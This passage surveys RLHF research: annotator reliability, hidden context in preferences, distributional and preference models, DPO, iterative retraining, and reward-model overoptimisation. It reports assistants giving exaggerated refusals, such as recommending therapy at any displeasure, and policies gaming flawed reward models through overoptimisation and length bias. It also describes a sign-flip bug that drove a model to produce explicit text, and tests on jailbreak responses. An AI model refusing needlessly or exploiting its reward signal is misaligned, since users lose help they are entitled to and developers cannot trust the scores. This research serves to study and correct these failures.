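The follow-up project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), used larger models and sent out comparisons in large batches, refitting the reward model on all the labels so far. The researchers also supervised the annotators much more closely. During paid training, new annotators saw the researchers' choices and the reasons for some of them. Annotators earned an hourly wage rather than a fee per comparison, so they had less reason to rush. Before reading a post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the least reliable annotators.

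| | 2019 project | 2020 project |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 60,000, best of four | 64,832, better of two |
| Agreement by pure chance | 25% | 50% |
| Two researchers agree | 61% | 73% |
| Two annotators agree | 46% | 72% |
| A researcher and an annotator agree | 38% | 73–77% |
| Annotators prefer the model's summary to the poster's | 96% | about 70% |

The agreement rates in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because agreeing on one of four summaries is harder than agreeing on one of two. Comparisons within a column are more informative. If annotators were just more careless than researchers, they should agree with a researcher more often than with each other. In 2019 they agreed with each other more often, as one would expect if they shared a habit that the researchers didn't have. The evidence is thin, since the 38 percent figure has a margin of error of 5 points and the paper's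 main text gives 46 percent for the same quantity. The 2020 figures show no such gap.

The last row therefore has the lower preference score but the better result. The 2019 annotators preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97 percent of the time, while the 2020 annotators gave low ratings to simple copying of Reddit posts. The two projects had different length limits, so this isn't a clean comparison. With news articles, even the 2020 annotators preferred the opening sentences to the reference summaries. On checking, the researchers mostly agreed with them, because many of the reference summaries left out a key point or contained facts that weren't in the article. Some of what looked like annotator error in 2019 may also have been due to faults in the reference summaries.

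Even with better labels, the reward model could be over-optimised. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of it with different KL penalties. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time.

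### Which errors more labels can fix

In the 2020 project, taking the majority answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Independent random errors would produce about the same improvement. Suppose everyone, including the researchers, independently picks the better summary 83 percent of the time. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.83² + 0.17² = 72 percent of the time. The majority of three is right 92 percent of the time and agrees with a researcher 78 percent of the time.

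Random labeling mistakes average out even if each comparison gets only one label, because the reward model learns from many similar comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues therefore usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more summaries. Leaving out their less reliable annotators didn't improve the reward model. But averaging preserves the order of the rewards better than the size of the gaps between them, so Christiano and colleagues assumed in their model that 10 percent of answers were random.

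Collecting more labels doesn't average out an error that annotators share. If most of them favour copied text, another 60,000 labels train the reward model to favour it more precisely. A bug in the 2019 project gave an extreme example, in which more accurate labels would only have made the model better at producing unwanted text. A code change flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty while the model was learning to write happy text. Annotators were following instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

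People can also change their standards. Ziegler and colleagues first tried asking for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted as annotators got used to the output of the improving policy. Knox and Stone had suspected the same of people training TAMER. Comparisons are less exposed to this because an annotator judges both summaries by the same standard, but annotators may still come to care more about, for example, brevity over time. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a fixed early model's summaries and the posters' own in most batches. The share of answers favouring each stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the group's average standard was stable, although two annotators drifting in opposite directions would also leave that average unchanged.

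Real disagreement and random error look the same in agreement rates. The figures above would be the same if nobody made mistakes and, on each pair, 17 percent of people preferred the other summary. Asking the same person again could separate the two, since people are more likely to repeat a preference than a mistake. The researchers agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so many of their disagreements probably came from missed details, though people also give way to each other in a discussion.

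Some comparisons have no right answer. For example, a bride posted that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary conveyed her situation but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first summary and three chose the second.

### A majority with little at stake

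When people split four to three over which summary is better, siding with the majority does little harm. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a case where siding with the majority is harmful. A company uses its customers' comparisons to train a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns not to mention the grant, even to students who need it.

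Suppose answer A leaves out the grant and answer B explains it. Sixty percent of students value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 5.

- average value of A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- average value of B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.0

B is worth more than three times as much as A on average, but A wins 60 percent of the comparisons. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's, so training pushes the chatbot towards A. Every student answered honestly and without error, but a comparison records only which answer a person prefers, so the reward model doesn't capture how much the minority cares. Its input also doesn't include which kind of student is involved. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't part of the reward model's input.

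If annotators compare every pair of options equally often, the learned rewards provably rank the options by their average win rate against all the others. This matches a voting rule called the Borda count. An example from the proofs shows that this ranking doesn't always agree with the majority.

| Option | Value to each person | Average value | Wins | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
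| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

A has the highest average value and beats both other options, yet B gets the highest reward because it beats C so easily. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have gotten the higher reward. In repeated rounds, the ranking of two responses could therefore flip because the policy has started to produce a third, even if no annotator's preferences have changed.

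Under this rule, people can also help their favorite win by lying about their other preferences. If the 60 percent who like A best falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls from 65 to 35 percent and A gets the highest reward. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but users who want to influence a product might do it.

Hidden context is harmless in some cases. The learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value if people's values for each option vary around its average in the same way, and independently from option to option. That condition fails in the Pell Grant example because opinions about B vary far more than opinions about A. The average also isn't always the right goal, since it gives the most weight to whoever feels most strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous. Liu,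 Shi and Sun still list differences between annotators among the problems for statisticians to work on in 2026.

### Learning a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model output a range of possible rewards for each response. In one version, each response gets a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell curve assigns to values below a given number. Training fits both outputs to the comparisons. A large σ marks a response whose value seems to depend on something the model can't see.

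Developers can use the spread to be cautious. Suppose a harmless refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a detailed answer to a dangerous question has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The dangerous answer ranks higher by mean. If developers instead score each response by the value it has a 1 percent chance of falling below, the refusal gets about −0.2 and the dangerous answer about −3.2.

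They tested this on comparisons that Anthropic had collected. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of them and the less harmful response in the other half. The prompts revealed which criterion annotators had used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers.

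| Reward model, trained on both criteria | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using the cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible values, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible values, using the cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

So the improvement comes from the caution, since both new models did worse than the ordinary one on the mean alone. The experiment tested only which response the reward models rated best and didn't involve training a chatbot on them.

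Caution can also lead to the worse choice when people disagree about the more valuable response. Explaining the Pell Grant is worth 0 to most students and 5 to the rest, for an average of 2, while a bland answer is worth 1 to everyone. The bland answer still gets the higher cautious score, and a better estimate of the spread wouldn't change that.

No method can always work out how much people value an option on average from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations that both value A at 0. In one, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the other, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so even unlimited comparisons would look the same. Developers would need other information, such as how strongly each person feels.

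### Preferences that go in circles

Sometimes the comparisons don't fit any ranking. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Giving each response a single score can't put A above B, B above C and C above A. The Bradley-Terry model fits these comparisons best by giving all three the same reward, which predicts an even split for every pair.

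*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the score with a preference model that takes the prompt and both responses together as input and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first response. This model can learn all three two-thirds majorities in the example.

There is no score to maximise, so training is set up as a game between two policies. Each tries to write the response that the preference model favours over the other's, with a KL penalty on both. Ignoring the penalty, the aim is a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. For example, a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives C. If a policy instead gives each of the three responses a third of the time, every opponent beats it exactly half the time.

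It isn't clear how much circular preferences matter in practice. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that people's choices can be circular, and suggest that the roughly 70 percent accuracy of typical reward models may be another sign. But noisy labels also limit accuracy. If each annotator makes the more common choice 83 percent of the time, no model can predict more than 83 percent of individual choices. In their tests, the preference model got 94.8 percent of reasoning comparisons right, while a Bradley-Terry model trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model got 87.8 percent. The two scored about the same on ordinary chat. Circular preferences seem unlikely on reasoning questions, so the gain may come from reading the two answers side by side.

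Learning preferences directly doesn't help the Pell Grant students, because A still beats B 60 percent of the time. Without a KL penalty, the game's solution is therefore to always give A. A policy can also exploit errors in a preference model, as it can in a reward model.

### Judging the decision instead of the result

Even careful annotators who agree with each other may be answering a different question from the one the reward model assumes. Christiano and colleagues' reward model adds up the reward within each clip and assumes that people prefer the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. They measure this by regret, which when actions have predictable results is

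regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

Suppose a delivery van is four steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret of the first clip is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and that of the second is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. With regret in place of reward, the logistic formula predicts that 98 percent of people prefer the first clip. When outcomes are random, the full definition uses each action's expected result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

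To test this, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. Roads and roadblocks cost a little, and coins added a little. After some practice drives, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a quiz about the game or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

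Regret predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 percent for the answer a person gave, so both models left most of the variation unexplained. Even among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position. Rewards learned with the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often when there were fewer than about 100 answers, but both models led to near-perfect driving with several hundred or more.

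The participants knew the true rewards, which annotators normally don't, and they all judged clips from one map. Still, the result fits what Ibarz and colleagues saw in Pong, where contractors favoured hitting the ball over scoring. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes what happens when people judge by regret but engineers fit a reward model as usual. The model then learns how much worse each action is than the best available one. Those values depend on the best routes through the map on which people judged the clips, so if a road closes, they may still penalise the detour that has become the best route.

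The two theories make the same prediction for the Reddit summaries. Both summaries in a comparison start from the same post, and the episode ends with the summary, so the one with the higher reward also has the lower regret. The predictions can differ in a longer conversation, where a clarifying question may be a good decision even though it gives the user nothing yet.

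## Chat assistants retrained in repeated rounds: Anthropic in 2022 and Llama 2

A chat assistant has to handle almost any request, often over several turns, so its reward model has to score a much wider range of responses than one used only for summarising Reddit posts. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Meta, which releases the Llama models, have both described in detail how they trained such an assistant in repeated rounds.

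### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked annotators to chat with a language model about anything they wanted help with. At each turn the model offered two responses, and the annotator picked the more helpful and honest one and continued the conversation from it. In a separate task, annotators tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two. The researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected annotators for the quality of their writing without screening for agreement with their own judgments, and annotators and researchers agreed only about 63 percent of the time.

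The reward model became less reliable as scores rose. To show this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. At first the two scores rose together, but after about 150,000 training samples they diverged, with the reward model used for training giving the higher score. The researchers point out that the two models may share some flaws, which this test can't detect.

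Bai and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning whether the predicted percentages match what people choose. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated overall, but it picked the better response less often when both had high scores. Two excellent responses are hard to tell apart, and Bai and colleagues also blame a lack of data, because the early models seldom wrote excellent responses and annotators had therefore seldom compared two of them. The lower accuracy at high scores matters because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards them.

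The KL penalty did little to constrain the policy. With a β of 0.001 and a divergence usually below 100, it usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, which is small next to a reward gap of 1. The researchers relied on new comparisons instead.

Roughly once a week for about five weeks, Anthropic's researchers had annotators compare responses from the newest policies. Each time, they trained a new reward model on both the new and all the earlier comparisons, then used it to train a new policy. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so annotators talked to several versions at once, including snapshots from different points in training.

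| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several samples (usually 16), chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Policies from the weekly rounds | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The final reward model scored the later responses higher, and many more of them fell in the upper tail of scores, where comparisons had been scarce. These scores alone are weak evidence of quality, because the policies had been trained to score well on earlier versions of the same reward model. But annotators also clearly preferred the weekly models to one trained only on the older comparisons.

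The weekly models had about 20 percent more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test. They trained two policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons. One used 44,000 comparisons from before RLHF, and the other used about 15,000 from each source in the table. Annotators preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so replacing some of the old comparisons with new ones improved the policy. However, this test doesn't separate the effect of the weekly rounds from that of the best-of-16 samples. The researchers also suspect that their annotators improved during the project, which would itself make later comparisons better. Even in the weekly rounds, annotators' ratings didn't match the reward model's predictions.

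New rounds also can't supply information that annotators aren't asked for. Many of Bai and colleagues' earlier policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. In the harmfulness task, annotators had always picked the more harmful response and continued the conversation from it. The data therefore contained many examples of behaviour to avoid but very few of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, so a flat refusal already scored near the top. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and they recommend asking annotators to choose the best response instead.

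### Llama 2

Meta ran a similar loop with far more data. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 14 weekly batches of comparisons, growing from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last, for a total of about 1.4 million. Meta used these to train five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before Meta trained each new version, annotators compared responses from the latest one, to limit distribution shift. They also compared the latest version with its predecessor, which showed whether anything had got worse.

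Annotators rated how much better their chosen response was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Meta subtracted a margin from the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry loss, and made it larger for clearer preferences, to train the reward model to score clear winners further above the rejected responses. With the largest margins, accuracy on clear winners rose from 79.1 to 80.7 percent, while accuracy on near-ties fell from 54.5 to 54.3 percent. The ratings add some information about preference strength that plain comparisons lack, but the gain from using them was small.

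Llama 2 had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training used the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test set, the 0.15 threshold caught 55 percent of unsafe responses.

Reward-model accuracy generally rose as the batches accumulated, and it hadn't levelled off by the end. The final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2 percent of Meta's helpfulness test pairs, with 80.7 percent agreement on clear winners and 54.7 percent on near-ties. Near-ties became much more common over the weeks, because a better chat model more often writes two good responses. Anthropic's figures of 74, 70 and 67 percent show the same effect. Accuracy on the newest comparisons can therefore fall even if the reward model isn't getting worse, so developers have to test the old and new reward models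 on the same pairs to tell whether it is.

Up to the fourth version, Meta trained the policy only by rejection sampling. The current model generated many responses to each prompt, and Meta trained it to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. This changes a policy fairly gently. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper limit of log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence between the best of n samples and the model that generated them. For 100 samples the limit is 3.6, whereas the paper notes that the divergence in Anthropic's training passed 25. KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so 3.6 means that typical responses have become about 37 times as likely as before, and 25 means about 70 billion times. The changes from rejection sampling add up over repeated rounds, however. Meta later applied PPO, a policy-gradient method, to the rejection-sampled model.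 PPO updates the policy after every small batch of its own responses instead of collecting all the samples in advance.

Each version up to the third learned only from samples written by the version before it. RLHF-V3, trained on samples from V2, was better overall but worse at writing poems that rhyme. *Llama 2* doesn't establish the cause, but one likely explanation is that each version started again from the base model, so it could keep a skill only if the selected samples showed it. If V2 seldom rhymed well, V3 had few good rhymes to copy. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem, though it gives no figures. Meta had kept the comparisons used to train the reward model, so they weren't the cause. Later simulations tested data retention and restarts under controlled conditions.

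To look for overoptimisation, Meta also scored its models with a more general reward model trained on public comparisons. The two scores didn't diverge, and the researchers suggest that the repeated updates helped prevent this. When GPT-4 judged the latest version of the largest model against ChatGPT, Meta's model won more than 60 percent of the time. But human evaluators, using a different set of about 4,000 prompts, preferred Meta's model 36 percent of the time and called 31.5 percent ties, so the two models were about even.

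### Training on comparisons without a reward model

PPO needs the policy, the reward model, the reference model and usually a fourth network in memory at once. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the policy on the comparisons directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

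π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are far too many responses to compute it. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

This means that every policy is the best policy for some reward function. A response has a high reward if the policy makes it much more likely than the reference model does. Rafailov and colleagues call the first term the implicit reward. The other term, with Z(x), is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels:

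P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. It is the ordinary reward-model loss, except that training adjusts the policy.

Responses A and B from the start of this reference had rewards of +0.5 and −0.5, and the SFT model gave them equally often. With β at 1, the best policy gave A 73 percent of the time, so the implicit rewards are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. Both are 0.12 below the original rewards, and the gap between them is still 1. Comparisons can't determine this shared shift, but it doesn't affect the best policy.

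Each DPO update makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The update is largest when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly, and it shrinks as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

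The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely. Suppose training halves the probability of A and cuts that of B to a tenth of its original value. With β at 1, the predicted chance of preferring A rises from 50 to 83 percent, and the loss falls. The lost probability goes to other responses, which annotators may never have compared.

### Repeating DPO with new comparisons

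DPO normally uses a fixed set of comparisons, so distribution shift affects it too. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that DPO can find the best policy only if that set covers the full range of prompts and responses. They consider this unrealistic because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. They propose repeating DPO in rounds. In each round, annotators compare new responses from the current policy, and DPO trains the policy on all the comparisons so far.

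This needs no separate reward model when people do the comparing. Xiong and colleagues always keep the original SFT model as the reference. Other versions use the previous round's policy, which weakens the KL penalty with every round. In the example above, if the best policy becomes the new reference and the rewards stay the same, A's share rises from 73 to 88 percent in the next round and 95 percent in the round after. Together, the three rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by three.

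Dong and colleagues published an open recipe for retraining in repeated rounds in 2024, using an 8-billion-parameter model and three rounds of 20,000 prompts. They couldn't afford annotators, so they used a reward model trained on public comparisons to rank the responses. The best and worst responses to each prompt became a new training pair, which gave the policy larger differences to learn from. This roughly follows the theory, in which one policy exploits what the data already show and another explores where the data leave uncertainty.

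| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 | 53.4 |
| DPO on fixed data | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 | 61.8 |
| Repeated DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 | 60.4 |

Repeated DPO did better on the three chat benchmarks and slightly worse on TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy. People had not judged any of the new responses, so the gain came from applying what the reward model had already learned to the responses the policy now wrote. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a reward model generalizes better to unfamiliar responses than a policy does. They also show that this training is easy to overdo, since they could push the AlpacaEval score to about 45, but performance on academic tests then dropped significantly. They chose the final model by having people read responses to randomly picked prompts.

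### Fresh comparisons against fixed ones

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest recent gains from fresh comparisons. It tests four ways of collecting comparisons for a 9-billion-parameter model. Offline RLHF collects all comparisons on responses from the SFT model. Periodic RLHF repeatedly collects 25,600 comparisons and then retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data so far, much as Anthropic did. Online RLHF makes small updates to both after every 64 comparisons. A further version of online RLHF also estimates how uncertain each reward is and uses this to choose which responses to compare.

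With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, that last version matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. Fresh data explains only part of the tenfold saving, because the method also chooses informative questions and adds a small positive number to every reinforcement signal. Without that addition, performance in online training rose for a while and then collapsed. A larger model supplied all the judgements, following the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the experiment leaves out the shared habits and changing standards of real annotators.

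Their results are also evidence against dropping the reward model. The best method they found without one did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with online RLHF that used one. One possible reason is that a reward model can score many new responses without further comparisons, while DPO learns only from pairs that someone has judged.

Updating after every small batch may not be necessary. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026), which uses repeated DPO to design proteins, cites a 2025 result by Lanchantin and others that semi-online training works as well as fully online training. In semi-online training, the policy writes a batch of outputs, which are scored, and then trains on that batch for several steps before writing more. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that takes less computation: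 generating one batch from the current model before training and mixing it with older comparisons. If developers train on the new and older data in turn instead of mixing them, the order matters. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that researchers seldom put the older data last, since the policy would then finish its training on responses unlike its own.

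The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) explains that fresh comparisons expose ranking mistakes that a fixed set hides, but only among responses the model produces. If an assistant never writes a thoughtful refusal, annotators can't prefer one. Annotators can get around this by writing responses themselves. Llama 2's annotators wrote thousands of example responses before RLHF, and Meta's later chat project has annotators rewrite bad ones.

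### AI judges and written principles

A language model can also do the annotators' job. *Llama 2* describes another Anthropic project from 2022, in which a model criticised and revised its own responses to produce the fine-tuning examples, and a model then replaced the human raters. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. People still write instructions for the model acting as judge, such as "choose the response that is less harmful". The judge receives these instructions with the prompt and both responses, and its choices train the reward model in the same way as other comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the main trade-off: AI judgements are easy to scale up but may pass on the judge's biases. Collecting more labels doesn't remove these biases, just as it doesn't remove habits that human annotators share.

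The training target is easier to revise when an AI judge compares replies using written instructions. If human annotators get new guidelines, their earlier comparisons still reflect the old guidelines, and someone has to pay for replacements. With an AI judge, developers can edit the instructions and have the judge relabel every stored pair. Anthropic could have reversed the question in its harmfulness task this way, although the stored conversations would still have lacked good replies to harmful requests. The edit affects the policy only after developers refit the reward model and retrain the policy, and the result depends on how the judge interprets the new wording.

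Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 and OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 set out principles for a whole assistant, and the companies can also revise these targets by editing the documents. Outsiders can learn from such a document alone what behaviour a company is aiming for, but not how the company turns the principles into training data, what share of the labels comes from AI, or how often it refits its reward models.

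### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta give a fuller account of a recent product in *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks. The first seven were internal, and the other eight went to the public, starting in July 2024.

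After each release, the team samples conversations from real users, which it hadn't done for Llama 2. It removes near-duplicates and limits each character to 3 percent of the conversations. Trained annotators then rank pairs of responses by how engaging they are. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and the team changes the questions it asks them as new failures turn up. It discards pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to score responses by those features. The team then trains a new policy with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

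People's rankings remain the main source of reward, though AI helps write some of the alternative responses that annotators compare. The team also trained models to predict whether users would, for example, give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These signals were noisy, and the team kept only those two, which it used to select examples for fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, discussed in a later section, shows what can happen when user ratings have more influence.

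Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement in week-long tests against a baseline, by up to 19.4 percent on the team's measure of depth. The characters also followed instructions better, with the success rate rising from 59.2 to 84.8 percent. The engagement results show that repeated retraining can keep improving the metric it optimizes, but engagement doesn't measure whether people were better off for chatting longer.

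Even this account omits some details, such as the proportion of conversations kept after removing near-duplicates, which Nie and colleagues give only as "p". They describe the development of conversational AI as largely opaque. Dong and colleagues had already complained that the data and training details for Claude and Llama 2 weren't fully available to outsiders. Researchers who want to know which parts of the loop matter have therefore mostly had to build their own loops, with a model in place of the annotators.

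## Simulated rounds: when retraining the reward model helps and when it entrenches errors

Measuring overoptimisation with human annotators is expensive. To find the point where the true reward starts to fall, researchers have to score the policy many times during training, and the differences from one point to the next are small. Most researchers therefore replace the annotators with a large reward model, which labels the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model and later scores the policy.

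### One round against a gold model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) developed this method at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, treated its score as the true reward, and called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models while tracking both the smaller models' scores and the gold model's.

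The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the true reward well:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the reward model picks one. In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β describes how strongly overoptimisation lowers the reward. If α is 1 and β is 0.4 in the second formula, the true reward peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence reaches 20, and at a divergence of about 148 the policy is no better than when it started. If β is 0.3 instead, the reward peaks at 3.1 when the divergence reaches 106. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was the same for reward models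 of every size, while β shrank as the reward model grew, so a somewhat better reward model allowed much more useful training.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a large difference, but making four passes over the original set had no effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

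The KL penalty did not change the true reward at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The true reward can fall during training only if the small model's errors depend on the kind of response, so that it consistently overrates some kinds and the policy can shift towards them. Suppose instead that the model's score were the true reward plus random error, with both following bell curves of the same width. A response that scored 2 points above average would then be, on average, 1 point better than average. Training would raise the true reward by half as much as the score, but would never lower it.

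These experiments used GPT-3 models and are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused their method and curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second formula also fits DPO and similar algorithms, which have no separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements are used as the true reward.

### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

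Gao and colleagues collected comparisons only once, while Wolf and colleagues repeated the whole loop four times. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their gold model had 7 billion. Most of their reward models had 70 million parameters, though they repeated some tests with 160-million-parameter models. Each round used 6,000 steps of PPO and comparisons for 1,000 instructions, and every reward model was trained from the same starting point. They ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except one that they ran with only four because of limited resources.

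They varied three things.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | Latest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds did best, and the sample slightly beat the latest round |
| Which reward model to use | The latest, a combination of all the models' scores, or an average of their weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
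| Where the policy restarts | The SFT model, the latest policy, or a blend | The SFT model was most reliable and the latest policy did worst |

When Wolf and colleagues kept all comparisons and restarted from the SFT model, the gap between the two scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, policies that moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200 ended up with negative gold scores. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive regardless of how they handled the data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained at the end.

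Keeping the comparisons from every round also gives the reward model more data. By the fourth round, the reward models that kept everything were trained on comparisons for 4,000 instructions, and the others on comparisons for 1,000. Comparisons for 1,000 instructions sampled from all four rounds were only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, so quantity seems to have mattered more than variety. The reward models were probably short of data, since Gao and colleagues' models learned almost nothing from so few comparisons. A developer who already has a million comparisons might gain less from keeping the old ones.

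Combining the reward models from all rounds looked more useful at the larger size of 160 million parameters, where averaging their scores or taking the lowest came close to the results of keeping all the data. The drawback is that several models must score each response during training.

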